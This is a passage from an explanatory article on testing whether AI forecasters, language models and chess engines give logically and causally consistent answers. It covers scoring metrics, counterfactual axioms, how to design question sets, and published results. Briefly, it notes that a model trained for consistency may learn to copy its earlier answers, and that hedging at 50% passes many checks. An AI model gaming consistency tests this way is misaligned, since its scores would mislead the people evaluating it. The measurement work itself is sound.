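The method also works for conditional questions. If the condition turns out false, both sides call off the bet. In the first section's example, an AI estimated that 80% of patients recover with the drug and 50% without it, and that 90% of those who recover with it would have recovered anyway. The trader's best prices are about 73%, 62% and 85%, which are coherent because 85% of 73% is 62%. The score is about 0.052. Most other kinds of check have no convenient formula, so Paleka and colleagues compute the score numerically. Their program adjusts the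 prices step by step, raising the profit equally in every possible outcome until it can rise no further.

Their second score, the frequentist metric, compares the contradiction with the error one would expect from an honest but imprecise forecaster. Imagine a forecaster that simulates the world n times and reports how often an event occurred. Its estimates will vary by chance, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n for an event of probability p. This variance is largest near 50% and smallest near 0% and 100%. For a statement and its negation, the metric is

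|P + N − 1| ÷ √( P(1 − P) + N(1 − N) + 0.001 ),

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero when the AI is certain. The pair (0.5, 0.6) gets about 0.14 and (0.89, 0.01) about 0.30. So this metric also treats the second pair as worse, but only by a factor of two.

Which score to use depends on what the answers are for. If a hospital wants to know how many more patients will recover, a 10-point contradiction is equally bad anywhere on the scale, and the sure-loss score is fine. For a rare but fatal side effect, the arbitrage metric is better at picking out the contradictions that matter. However, an AI that is certain of two contradictory statements gets an infinite score on this metric, which makes any total or average useless. A tester therefore has to cap the scores or keep answers slightly away from 0% and 100%.

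### Noise and thresholds

An AI may put a candidate's chances at 48% on one run and 50% on the next, so almost every forecaster would be incoherent by a strict standard. Paleka and colleagues therefore count a violation only above a threshold. For the arbitrage metric, the threshold is 0.01, roughly the score of (0.5, 0.6), which they liken to giving the Democrats and the Republicans a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election. For the frequentist metric, they imagine a forecaster that runs 400 simulations and allow it 2.58 standard deviations, which gives a threshold of 0.129. The pair (0.5, 0.59) scores 0.128, just below that threshold.

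These thresholds are chosen settings. The 400 simulations in particular do not estimate how much any real AI varies, which Paleka and colleagues leave to future work.

The answers in our main example (70%, 30% and 35%) would pass. Their arbitrage score is only about 0.002, and their frequentist score, with the three answers' variances added up in the same way, is about 0.06. The frequentist metric wouldn't count a violation until the third answer dropped to just under 30%, ten points below the minimum. So an AI can give answers that contradict each other by simple arithmetic and still pass. This is reasonable for a forecaster that gives a rough guess each time, but much less so for an AI that saw all three questions together and could have done the sum. A tester can avoid the problem by reporting the exact result as well as the one with a threshold.

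Better still, the tester can measure the noise. Suppose each answer varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, independently of the others. The contradiction in our example combines three answers, so chance alone gives it a standard deviation of 5 × √3, about 8.7 points, and a 5-point shortfall on one run means little. But if the tester averages 25 runs, the standard deviation drops to 1.7 points, and a 5-point shortfall is nearly three standard deviations from zero. The contradiction is then in the AI's typical answers, which is more interesting than a contradiction in one sample.

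If an AI's answers are coherent on every run, averaging its unconditional probabilities across runs keeps them coherent, because a mixture of probability distributions is itself a probability distribution. Averaging conditional probabilities can make the answers incoherent. Suppose that on one run the AI answers that 20% of patients recover if treated and that all of these would have recovered anyway, so 20% recover either way. On another run it answers that all patients recover if treated and that none would have recovered anyway, so 0% recover either way. Both runs are coherent, but the averages are 60%, 50% and 10%, and 50% of 60% is 30%, not 10%. A tester who plans to average should ask what share of all patients would recover either way, then calculate the conditional figure from the averages.

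Noise also causes more violations for some true answers than for others. If the drug harms nobody, the true share who recover only if treated is exactly 40%, the lowest value allowed, and unbiased noise will make the AI's answers contradict each other about half the time. If the true share is 55%, the same noise will rarely cause a contradiction. Two AIs with equally noisy answers can therefore have very different violation rates if the tester asks them about different drugs.

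### Adding up the scores

To compare two AIs, a tester needs to combine the results of many checks into one score. Fluri and colleagues used a different score for each kind of check and rescaled them all to run from 0 to 1, but the sum of such scores is hard to interpret. Paleka and colleagues see a common unit as a main advantage of the arbitrage metric, since every score is a profit in the same currency and a tester can add them up.

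A total still depends on how the score grows with the size of a contradiction. Near 50%, the arbitrage score is proportional to the square of that size. The pair (0.5, 0.51) scores about 0.0001, a hundredth of the score for (0.5, 0.6), so a hundred one-point contradictions add up to the same total as one ten-point contradiction. With a linear score, ten would be enough. Compared with a linear score, the arbitrage score therefore favors an AI with many small contradictions over one with a few large ones.

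The sure-loss score is less suited to addition because it depends on how many tickets the bettor needs. A 10-point contradiction scores 0.05 when it involves two answers and 0.025 when it involves four. The score works more like a worst case. Adding questions to the program can never lower it, because the bettor can ignore them.

Any total of violations also counts some errors more than once. A wrong answer that appears in ten sets of questions may produce ten violations, so the total depends as much on how the tester reused the questions as on the AI.

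### The complete rules for counterfactual probabilities

The sure-loss program assumes a complete list of response types, which raises the question of whether the axioms and the probability rules together imply every constraint on the probabilities. Ibeling and Icard proved that they do for models without feedback. Their system handles comparisons between the probabilities of any combinations of counterfactual statements, or between sums and products of those probabilities. One example is "The share who recover only if treated is at least 40%."

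Only a few of the rules are about probability. No probability is negative. The probability of A is the sum of the probabilities of "A and B" and "A and not B". Statements that are equivalent by the logic of counterfactuals have the same probability. This last rule brings in composition and the previous section's other axioms for single patients. The rest are ordinary logic, sixteen rules of algebra, and a version of acyclicity. In that version, if X affects Y in a nonzero share of patients and Y affects Z in a nonzero share, then Z affects X in none.

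The proof shows why response types are enough. Ibeling and Icard rewrite the probability of each statement as the sum of the shares of the types that fit it, which turns a set of answers into a system of equations and inequalities with the shares as unknowns. If the system has a solution, they use it to build a causal model in which one hidden variable determines each patient's type. If it has no solution, a theorem about polynomials guarantees that a contradiction can be derived with the algebra rules.

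This result covers finite sets of statements. Barbero and Virtema (2023), in *Strongly complete axiomatization for a logic with probabilistic interventionist counterfactuals*, explain why no ordinary proof system can extend it to all infinite sets. If a probability is at most 1, at most 1/2, at most 1/3, and so on without end, it must be 0. But an ordinary proof uses only finitely many premises, and any finite number of these is consistent with a tiny positive probability. Barbero and Virtema solve this problem by adding two rules that take infinitely many premises. The restriction to finite sets matters little in practice, because a tester asks only finitely many questions.

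Their language has no sums or products of probabilities, but it allows one intervention to follow another, with an observation in between. It can naturally express a question such as "Suppose she had taken the drug, and her fever had then fallen. If someone had then stopped the drug, would she have recovered?", which Ibeling and Icard's language has no obvious way to express.

### How hard the full test becomes

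The number of response types grows extremely fast with the number of variables. Suppose all variables are yes/no and their causal order is known. The first variable has two possible values, the second has 4 ways to respond to the first, and the third has 16 ways to respond to the first two. That gives 2 × 4 × 16 = 128 types. A fourth variable brings the total to 32,768 and a fifth to more than two billion. Each type adds an unknown to the linear program.

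If a set of k answers is coherent, some spread over at most k + 1 types fits it. This follows from a standard result in linear algebra, because the shares have to satisfy only k + 1 equations, one for each answer and one to make the shares add up to 100%. For three answers, four types are enough even if there are two billion to choose from. Such a spread is short to write down and quick to check. There is no known way to prove incoherence that is equally short, because the proof has to show that the bets win against every type.

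*From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard the coherence test is for different kinds of question. For each kind, the test is among the hardest problems in the class named in the table. The class NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find.

| What the answers involve | Ordinary probabilities | Effects of interventions | Counterfactuals |
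|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, written out in full | NP | NP | NP |
| Sums and products | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ |
| Sums in short notation | NP^PP | PSPACE | NEXP |
| Products, and sums in short notation | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ |

In the last two columns, each class contains the one above it, so the test in each row is at least as hard as the test in the row above. ∃ℝ contains the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. PSPACE problems need only a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. For NEXP problems, even writing down a solution can take exponentially long. NP^PP lies between NP and PSPACE and involves both searching for a solution and counting. Nobody knows how NP^PP compares with ∃ℝ, so for ordinary probabilities the third row may not be harder than the second. The class succ-∃ℝ is like ∃ℝ, except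 that the equations may be far too long to write out and the computer gets only a short recipe for generating them.

Counterfactual questions are no harder than questions about ordinary events in the first two rows, but they are harder in the third. "Short notation" means the summation sign, which lets a statistician average over every combination of 30 yes/no symptoms without writing out about a billion terms. *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality* (van der Zander, Bläser and Liśkiewicz, 2023) worked out the bottom row for ordinary probabilities and interventions, but showed only that counterfactuals are at least as hard. Dörfler and colleagues then proved that they are no harder. A tester who asks for individual percentages will mostly stay in the first row.

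A tester can easily leave that row by accident, though. "90% of those who recover on the drug would have recovered anyway" still counts as a sum, because it multiplies an unknown share by a known number. "The drug is more likely to help women than men" compares two ratios of unknown shares, which leads to products. A claim that two things are independent also leads to products, unless the tester knows the probability of one of them, as with a coin toss in a trial. Asking the AI for figures instead of comparisons keeps the test in the easier class.

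These results describe the worst case, and small problems can be much easier. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger, 2025) proves this for counterfactual answers that involve only sums. Its algorithm also uses a linear program over the ways a single hidden variable can determine how all the others respond. The running time grows polynomially with the number of questions, and its exponential part depends only on the number of variables and the number of values each can take. With three yes/no variables, a tester can ask thousands of questions and check all the answers together, using 128 unknowns for each of the six possible causal orders.

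Ganian and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, it isn't enough to have few variables if each can take many values, or to have only yes/no variables if there are many of them. The result doesn't extend to products either.

The test can be easier for ordinary events. It stays manageable even with many variables if the variables take few values and a network linking any two that appear in the same probability looks roughly like a tree. A long chain of political forecasts, where each question concerns only neighbouring events, might qualify. This shortcut provably fails once the questions involve interventions, so it isn't available for counterfactuals.

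When there are too many variables for the full test, a tester can run the program on small groups of answers. This misses contradictions that appear only across groups, but it never flags consistent answers as contradictory.

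## Writing question sets that test the axioms

Every score in the last section depends on the questions being related in the way the tester intended. If they are not, the program reports contradictions between answers that are all correct. To run a test, the tester chooses a case, writes the related questions, checks that their wording preserves the intended relation, asks each question in a separate session, repeats the questions to measure noise, and scores the answers.

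### Choosing a case and writing the questions

The fever example helped explain composition, but it would make a poor test. If a question says that someone also brought the patient's fever down, an AI might picture an ice bath, which could harm her. Its answers could then break composition because of a flaw in the question rather than a mistake by the AI.

A better case has variables with only a few possible values, a time attached to each, and an obvious way to set each one without side effects. For a test of composition, the tester could put this text at the head of every question:

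> At 2:00 a.m. a fire started in the storeroom of a bookshop. Nobody was in the building. The smoke detector had no battery. With a battery, it phones the fire station, which is twenty minutes away, and signals the sprinkler. The sprinkler was last serviced nine years ago. It can start only at 2:10 a.m., and it then runs for an hour. It did not start that night, and the books did not survive. "The books survived" means that at least half of them were fit to sell the next morning. In the question below, someone changes only what the question mentions, and the change has no other direct effect. Everything that does not depend on the change stays as it was that night. Answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell".

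Each session then contains one of these questions:

1. Suppose the detector had contained a working battery. Would the sprinkler have started?
2. Suppose the detector had contained a working battery. Would the books have survived?
3. Suppose the detector had contained a working battery and a timer had also started the sprinkler. Would the books have survived?
4. Suppose the detector had contained a working battery and a blocked pipe had kept the sprinkler from starting. Would the books have survived?
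5. Suppose the detector had contained a working battery and a blocked pipe had kept the sprinkler from starting. Would the sprinkler have started?
6. Suppose the owner had made sure that the detector contained no battery. Would the books have survived?

If the answer to question 1 is yes, composition requires questions 2 and 3 to have the same answer. If it is no, questions 2 and 4 must have the same answer. If the AI cannot tell whether the sprinkler would have started but gives the same answer to questions 3 and 4, it must also give that answer to question 2, because the sprinkler would either have started or not. Question 3 uses a timer to start the sprinkler because a person who started it by hand could also have phoned the fire station.

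Questions 5 and 6 are controls for the composition checks, though they look easy and reveal little on their own about an AI's grasp of causes. Question 5 tests effectiveness, and question 6 tests the special case of composition that ties answers to the record, so the correct answer to both is no. An AI that ignores the clause about the timer or the pipe gives the same answer to questions 2, 3 and 4, and so passes every composition check. Question 5 catches this AI if it answered yes to question 1. An AI that says yes to everything also passes the composition checks, but both controls catch it.

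Composition is the most informative axiom to test, provided that the outcome depends on more than one route. Here the books could survive because of the sprinkler or the firefighters. An AI that guesses yes or no at random passes composition on half of all sets, so one set proves little, but it would pass ten sets in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. To test uniqueness and definiteness, the tester asks the opposite question in a separate session. This mostly detects noise and a habit of agreeing with whatever the question suggests. Testing reversibility adds nothing for a case without feedback if the AI obeys the other axioms, but it has a different use, covered below in the discussion of the word "if".

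A tester who wants probabilities can ask the same questions and request percentages. Suppose the AI gives the books a 50% chance of surviving with the battery and the sprinkler running, and 40% with the battery and no sprinkler. Given these two answers, the chance of survival with the battery, if the sprinkler is left to respond, could be anything from 0% to 90%. If the AI also answers Question 1 with a 90% chance that the battery would have started the sprinkler, the range shrinks to between 40% and 60%.

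### Setting a variable and then undoing it

Composition also supplies a test in which someone makes a change and then reverses it. If nothing has depended on the change in the meantime, the result must be the same as if nobody had touched anything. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, built a prompt template on this idea and call the property double counterfactual consistency. The case must not state the outcome, or the AI can copy it. An arithmetic problem works well:

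- **First session.** A bakery bakes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells three quarters of the rolls by noon. How many rolls are left at noon?
- **Second session.** A bakery bakes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells three quarters of the rolls by noon. Suppose it had baked 15 trays instead and had still sold three quarters of the rolls. How many rolls would have been left at noon?
- **Third session.** A bakery planned to bake 15 trays of 8 rolls and to sell three quarters of the rolls by noon, which would have left [the AI's second answer]. Suppose that, before baking began, the baker had changed the number of trays to 12 and nothing else. How many rolls would have been left at noon?

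The correct answers are 24, 30 and 24, but the check only compares the first with the third. An AI that answers 48 in the second session, because it assumes that customers would still have bought only 72 rolls, passes if its first and third answers are both 24. The words "before baking began" are essential because reversing a change later may not undo its effects. In the bookshop, putting a battery into the detector at midnight and removing it at 1:00 a.m. restores the original situation, but removing it at 2:30 a.m. does not, because the sprinkler may already have run.

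In the template of Lin and colleagues, the AI makes up both the change and its reversal, and answers all three questions in one response. This saves the tester work, but a mismatch may come from either a wrong reversal or inconsistent answers. In several transcripts that Lin and colleagues examined, the model had reversed its own change wrongly, in one case by repeating it. If the tester writes the reversal, a mismatch is evidence that the answers are inconsistent.

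A single response also lets the AI see its first answer when it writes the last one. Lin and colleagues warn that a model trained to make the two match may learn to repeat itself, and they suggest generating each answer separately and passing on only the previous one. The sessions above follow that suggestion. The final comparison can also produce false alarms. Lin and colleagues compare answers as strings of characters, so equal numbers in different formats may count as a mismatch.

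### Confirming that the questions are related

The axioms relate the answers to a set of questions through the form of the questions, so a tester can write a template and fill in the variables. Mistakes then come only from filling in the template. A language model can write more varied questions, but it may produce sets that lack the required relation, and someone has to find those sets.

Paleka and colleagues automated this for forecasting questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, combined pairs of questions into larger ones, such as "Will both of the following occur?" Many pairs make no sense together, such as a question about the value of SpaceX and one about rice production in Sri Lanka. A model therefore first scored 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the 200 highest-scoring ones for each kind of check. Another call to the model then rejected any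 set that lacked the intended relation.

Their instructions for checking that one statement implies another show what can go wrong. The checker has to reject a pair if the implication needs an extra assumption. For example, "At least half the world's population lives in Asia in 2050" implies that Asia has at least 3 billion people only if we assume the world has at least 6 billion. The checker also has to reject pairs that are equivalent or in which the second statement is just a vaguer version of the first. In the bookshop example, an easy mistake to make is using "Would the fire have destroyed the books?" as the opposite of "Would the books have survived?" If a third of the books had been fit to sell, an AI could reasonably answer no to both.

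Errors still get through. One processed question that Paleka and colleagues print as an example has a title about SpaceX landing people on Mars "before 2030", but its detailed criteria accept a landing up to the end of 2030. Their prompt for step-by-step reasoning tells the forecaster to give a small probability if the question is *unlikely* to resolve NO, which is backwards. An AI that follows one half of such an instruction in one session and the other half in the next will contradict itself because of the faulty wording.

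*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) measures how many bad question sets remain after checking. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write questions related to each forecasting question: its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a ladder of increasingly general events. A language model judge approved all but one of 1,581 opposites and all but 25 of 1,587 ladders, but rejected 35 of 404 sets of alternatives. The researchers then read 50 approved sets of each kind and found no mistakes. If 5.82% of approved sets were bad, a sample of 50 would contain none about one time in twenty, so they report 5.82% as the upper bound for each kind.

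A tester can use this bound to decide how small a violation rate is worth reporting. If an AI has a 4% violation rate and up to 5.82% of the question sets may be faulty, the AI may have made no mistakes. Lowering the bound to 1% would require checking about 300 sets and finding none faulty. Counterfactual sets may also be harder to check than these, because the reader has to confirm that each variable means the same thing in every question, that each change comes before its effects, and that no question brings in a new fact.

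### Asking and repeating

Whether to use one session or several depends on what the tester wants to know. If the AI sees all the questions together, it can adjust its later answers to fit the earlier ones, so the test measures whether it can stay consistent with what it has already said. Separate sessions test whether it reaches compatible answers each time it starts from the same facts, which matters when different people consult a system about the same case. Paleka's and Yuan's teams both used separate sessions. The tester should switch off any memory that carries information between sessions and keep the model version and settings the same.

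Yes/no answers work when the facts determine the outcome. When they don't, the tester has to allow an answer such as "cannot tell", as in tests of definiteness, so that the AI isn't forced to choose. But an AI that always says "cannot tell" passes nearly every test, so the tester should report how often it gives that answer. Asking for probabilities also avoids forcing a choice, but Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always says 50% passes several of their checks.

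Giving the model a role, such as the "well-calibrated forecaster" in both teams' prompts, helps if the role is the same in every session, but there is little reason to use one for yes/no questions about a fully described case. Paleka and colleagues let the forecaster reason freely and had a second model extract the probability, because they worried that requiring structured output might make the reasoning worse. With this method, the tester also has to check the extraction.

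Repeating each question shows how much of a violation is noise. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of a forecaster based on GPT-5.1, violations fell by 42% for opposites and sets of alternatives and by 53% for ladders. The 42% is for squared errors, which would have fallen by 90% if they had come entirely from independent random variation. So a little more than half of that inconsistency was in the forecaster's average answers.

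### What "if" can mean

Some false alarms remain after all of this because "if" has several meanings. "If visits had been higher" can mean that we learn they were higher, that we make them higher, or that they were higher because earlier causes were different. Philosophers call the last reading backtracking. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives a small model in which these readings lead to different numbers.

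We can read their model as describing an online shop. All figures are relative to an ordinary day, which counts as 0. Visits equal advertising plus other influences, and sales equal advertising plus visits plus other influences. On one day, advertising was 1, visits were 2 and sales were 2, so the other influences added 1 to visits and subtracted 1 from sales. What would sales have been if visits had been 3?

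| Wording that fixes the reading | Advertising | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| "You learn that visits were 3 on some other day. What do you expect?" | 1.5 on average | 4.5 on average |
| "Suppose a link on a news site raised visits to 3 on some other day." | 0 on average | 3 on average |
| "Suppose a link on a news site had raised visits to 3 on this day." | 1 | 3 |
| "Suppose more advertising had raised visits to 3 on this day." | 2 | 4 |

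Learning that visits were high suggests that there was a lot of advertising, which also raises sales directly. A link on a news site raises visits without changing advertising. On the particular day, half of the extra visits could also have come from advertising and half from other influences, in which case sales would have been 3.5. The phrase "if visits had been 3" doesn't specify which of these cases the tester means.

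Now suppose an AI answers three questions about that day in separate sessions:

- If visits had been 3, how much advertising would there have been? 2.
- If visits had been 3, what would sales have been? 3.
- If visits had been 3 and advertising had been 2, what would sales have been? 4.

Composition requires the last two answers to be the same, because the AI said that advertising would have been 2 anyway. But each answer is correct on some reading of its question. The AI backtracked in the first question, looking for the cause of the extra visits, and treated the second as a question about raising visits.

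People switch in the same way. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments in which participants were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined state, while most did not when asked about its effects. An AI trained on human writing may well do the same. The researchers also cite a philosopher's argument that counterfactuals in history normally backtrack, so historical events make risky test cases.

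An AI that backtracks every time is harder to notice, because its answers satisfy composition. If it always imagines the smallest change in earlier circumstances that would produce the condition, it is following a version of Lewis's closest-world rule, which obeys composition but not reversibility. For example, the AI says that with 3 visits there would have been advertising of 2, and that with advertising of 2 there would have been 3 visits, yet the actual day had neither 3 visits nor advertising of 2. It also appears to break acyclicity, since visits seem to affect advertising and advertising affects visits. A tester who finds composition intact and these two axioms broken should suspect the AI's interpretation of the questions before its reasoning.

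Backtracking also makes some questions unanswerable. If a drug always brings down fever, a patient could not ordinarily have taken it and stayed feverish, so "that's impossible" is a fair reply. Question 4 in the bookshop set therefore mentions a blocked pipe, to give the AI a way for the sprinkler to fail despite the battery.

The remedy is to state what the change does not affect. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that uses counterfactual questions to expose a language model's mistakes, and formally specifies that anything the changed action cannot affect keeps its original value. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) applies the same rule to a puzzle in which a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Someone's smoking is evidence that they have the lesion, but making them smoke would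 not give it to them. The second paragraph of the bookshop prompt states this rule in everyday words.

Image generators raise the same problem. In *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) ask what a handwritten digit would have looked like had its intensity been higher. Thicker strokes go with higher intensity in their data, so their backtracking method also makes the digit thicker. A tester who expected only the intensity to change would count the thicker strokes as an error.

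### Vague conditions and shifting facts

Even with the reading fixed, a condition can be ambiguous. "If the fire had started later" could mean a minute later or during opening hours, when a bookseller would have been there with an extinguisher. An AI may assume the first when asked about the sprinkler and the second when asked about the books. Stating the time removes the ambiguity.

Unstated facts shift in the same way. Without the sentence about the empty building, an AI might assume a night guard is present when the question mentions the detector's alarm but not when it mentions the timer. Web search can have the same effect. Yuan and colleagues used a forecaster that searched the web for each question, so two related forecasts could rest on different articles. For counterfactual questions, it is safer to switch off search and give the AI the same documents every time.

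No description covers everything, so it also helps to ask the AI for the assumptions behind each answer. Yuan and colleagues had their forecaster list reasons for and against each forecast, along with the main uncertainties. If two contradictory answers rest on different assumptions, the tester knows what to add to the description. Or the tester can start from a causal model and describe all of its equations in words. *CausalProfiler* generates such models at random and by default uses only values that appear in data sampled from the model, which avoids questions about impossible combinations. The tester can then compute the true answers, so if a set of correct answers violates an axiom, the test must contain an error.

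When the true answers are unknown, the tester has to read the violations as carefully as Yuan and colleagues read the approved question sets. For a sample of violations, the tester can check whether all the answers are reasonable under a single reading of the questions. The tester can then add the intended reading and any missing facts to the questions and ask the AI again. Contradictions that disappear were probably false alarms, and the tester should report the violation rate before and after this correction.

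## Results on chess engines and AI forecasters

Chess produces almost no false alarms of this kind, because the rules determine whether two positions are equivalent and wording plays no part. It is also a good test for a method that doesn't need a judge stronger than the system being checked, since computers have long outplayed people. Fluri and colleagues began with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any human. Even a beginner can tell when Leela has given equivalent positions different ratings, though a grandmaster may not be able to tell whether it has rated a difficult position correctly.

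### A superhuman chess engine

Leela explores possible continuations of a game and then rates the position from −1 to 1. A rating of 1 means the player whose turn it is should win if both sides play as well as possible, 0 means a draw, and −1 means a loss.

Two of the four checks compare a position with the one that follows it. If a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change the expected result, so the rating should stay the same. The rating should also stay the same, or very nearly, when the player makes the move Leela recommends, because it already assumes best play. Both checks resemble composition, since the player makes a move that was already expected.

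The other two compare equivalent boards. Swapping White's and Black's positions leaves the player to move just as well off. If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, direction doesn't matter, so rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect the game.

For three of the checks, Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 positions from Caissabase, a database of chess games. Positions without pawns are rare in master games, so for the fourth check they generated 200,000 at random, compared each with seven rotated or reflected versions, and recorded the largest difference in rating. The table shows the share of positions where two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

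| Check | Positions | Gap over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | <0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | <0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

Small gaps after a recommended move are not errors, because the game is then one move shorter and slightly less uncertain, so the rating may drift a little. The first row is not comparable with the others because it shows the largest of several gaps and uses artificial positions.

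The large gaps are real mistakes. A gap of more than 0.25 after a recommended move occurred in about one position in 500, or roughly once every dozen games for a player who makes 40 moves a game. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because White could now checkmate. Rotating or mirroring a board changed the estimated winning chances by as much as 69 percentage points.

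Chance cannot explain these gaps. Fluri and colleagues ran Leela in a deterministic mode, where the same board always gets the same rating.

Searching more positions reduced Leela's failures, but slowly. By default, Leela examined 400 positions before giving a rating. When Fluri and colleagues raised this to 3,200, eight times as many, failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the gap. The decline was nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each doubling of the search removed a fairly constant share of the remaining failures, between 30% and 47%. If the trend continued, removing 99% of the failures would take at least 160 times as much search, and perhaps 6,000 times as much.

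### Searching for failures on purpose

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare mistakes, so Fluri and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm. It repeatedly kept and varied the pawnless positions where Leela's ratings of the rotated and reflected boards differed most.

With Leela examining 1,600 positions, random search found a gap of more than 0.75 in 0.01% of the boards it tried. The genetic algorithm found one in 0.09% of boards in its first run and 0.2% in its second. The second run also found a gap of more than 1, which random search never did at this strength. But random search found more of the small gaps. 15% of its boards had a gap of more than 0.05, against about 9% for the genetic algorithm, which concentrates on the worst cases.

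The random search estimates how often Leela fails on boards of a certain type. The genetic search shows how bad the failures can get and how easily someone looking for them can find them, but its 0.2% is not Leela's failure rate on positions it would meet in a game.

Fluri and colleagues repeated the four checks on Stockfish, another superhuman engine, which searches in a different way. They tested a version that rates positions with a neural network and a version that uses rules written by human experts. Most of Stockfish's ratings were consistent to within 0.25, but it too failed each check on some positions. The two engines' ratings do not mean quite the same thing, so the sizes of their inconsistencies can't be compared directly.

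### Early tests on language models

The same study tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models now long out of date, on questions about the future. A score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 counted as a strong violation. Strong violations fell from 53% with GPT-3.5-turbo to 11% with GPT-4 for pairs of opposite questions, from 31% to 13% for rewordings, and from 42% to 16% for quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the 100-metre world record or the number of people who have climbed Everest.

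Progress was much slower on Bayes' rule, which requires the probability of A given B, times the probability of B, to equal the probability of B given A, times the probability of A. The share of strong violations fell only from 69% to 59%. Fluri and colleagues took this as a sign that complicated checks could keep exposing failures as models improve. Part of the high rate comes from the scoring, however. The Bayes score is a square root, so two products that differ by just over 0.04 count as a strong violation, whereas the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to more than 20 points above or below 100%. Comparing the two models is fairer, and the average Bayes score fell only from 0.28 to 0.25.

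The researchers asked the models the same question four times to see how much of the inconsistency was random. Chance accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations they had found by rewording questions.

They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects, using real criminal records, and then altered each record in ten ways to make it clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one. Fluri and colleagues attribute the low rate to how little information each record contained. With so few facts, a model can stay consistent by following a simple rule, whether or not that rule is legally sound.

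### Ten checks on fifteen forecasters

Paleka and colleagues extended this work in 2024 with ten checks. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, most both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 15 forecasters. None searched the web.

The researchers took 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, two sites where people forecast events, and had a language model write another 1,000 from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended, so they could measure accuracy as well as consistency. Each forecaster answered 500 sets of related questions per check, except the expensive o1-preview, which answered 50.

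The table shows how often o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, broke each rule. A violation means an arbitrage score of at least 0.01, roughly as bad as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The last two columns show how strongly forecasters' inconsistency on each check correlated with their Brier scores. Lower is better for both, so a correlation near 1 means the more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

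| Check | What the answers must satisfy | o1-mini violations, forecasting sites | o1-mini violations, news | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 100% | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same answer | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q is at least as likely | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
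| And-or | P plus Q equals "either" plus "both" | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "Both" lies within the limits that P and Q set | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "Either" lies within the limits that P and Q set | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "Either" equals P plus "Q without P" | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "both" | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two-step conditional | The same rule for three events in a row | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
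| Expected evidence | P equals its average over Q and not-Q | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

Even after reasoning at length, o1-mini was inconsistent on more than half of the negation sets, which can be checked with a basic understanding of percentages. Failure rates were lowest for "and" and "consequence", where the rules only limit the range of allowed answers. Some of these failures may be noise.

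### Does consistency go with accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues report that consistency and accuracy go together on both sets of questions. The combined arbitrage score fits this pattern, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 with the Brier score, but some individual checks don't. Three of the ten correlations on the news questions are negative, meaning that forecasters with more violations of those checks tended to be slightly more accurate.

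The conditional checks did best by a wide margin, possibly because they catch a forecaster who always says 50%. That forecaster passes seven of the ten checks and fails only "but", "conditional" and "two-step conditional", which would require 50% times 50%, or 50% plus 50%, to equal 50%. These three checks also had the highest correlations on the news questions.

A model that moves its forecasts towards 50% when unsure will therefore look consistent on most checks but be less accurate, which would weaken the correlation between consistency and accuracy or even reverse it. Moving towards 50% doesn't make a model look more consistent on the conditional checks. Paleka and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it fits the "but" check badly on questions from forecasting sites, where that check's correlation was only 0.20.

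The small number of forecasters is a more serious problem. Each one supplies a single data point, and Paleka and colleagues dropped any that scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. They did this to avoid inflating their result, but it left at most 14 forecasters. With 14 independent forecasters, a measured correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.29 to 0.90, and one of −0.36 with anything from −0.75 to 0.21. The forecasters also weren't independent, because many were the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. So the conditional check very probably carries some information about accuracy, while the negative correlations may be due to chance.

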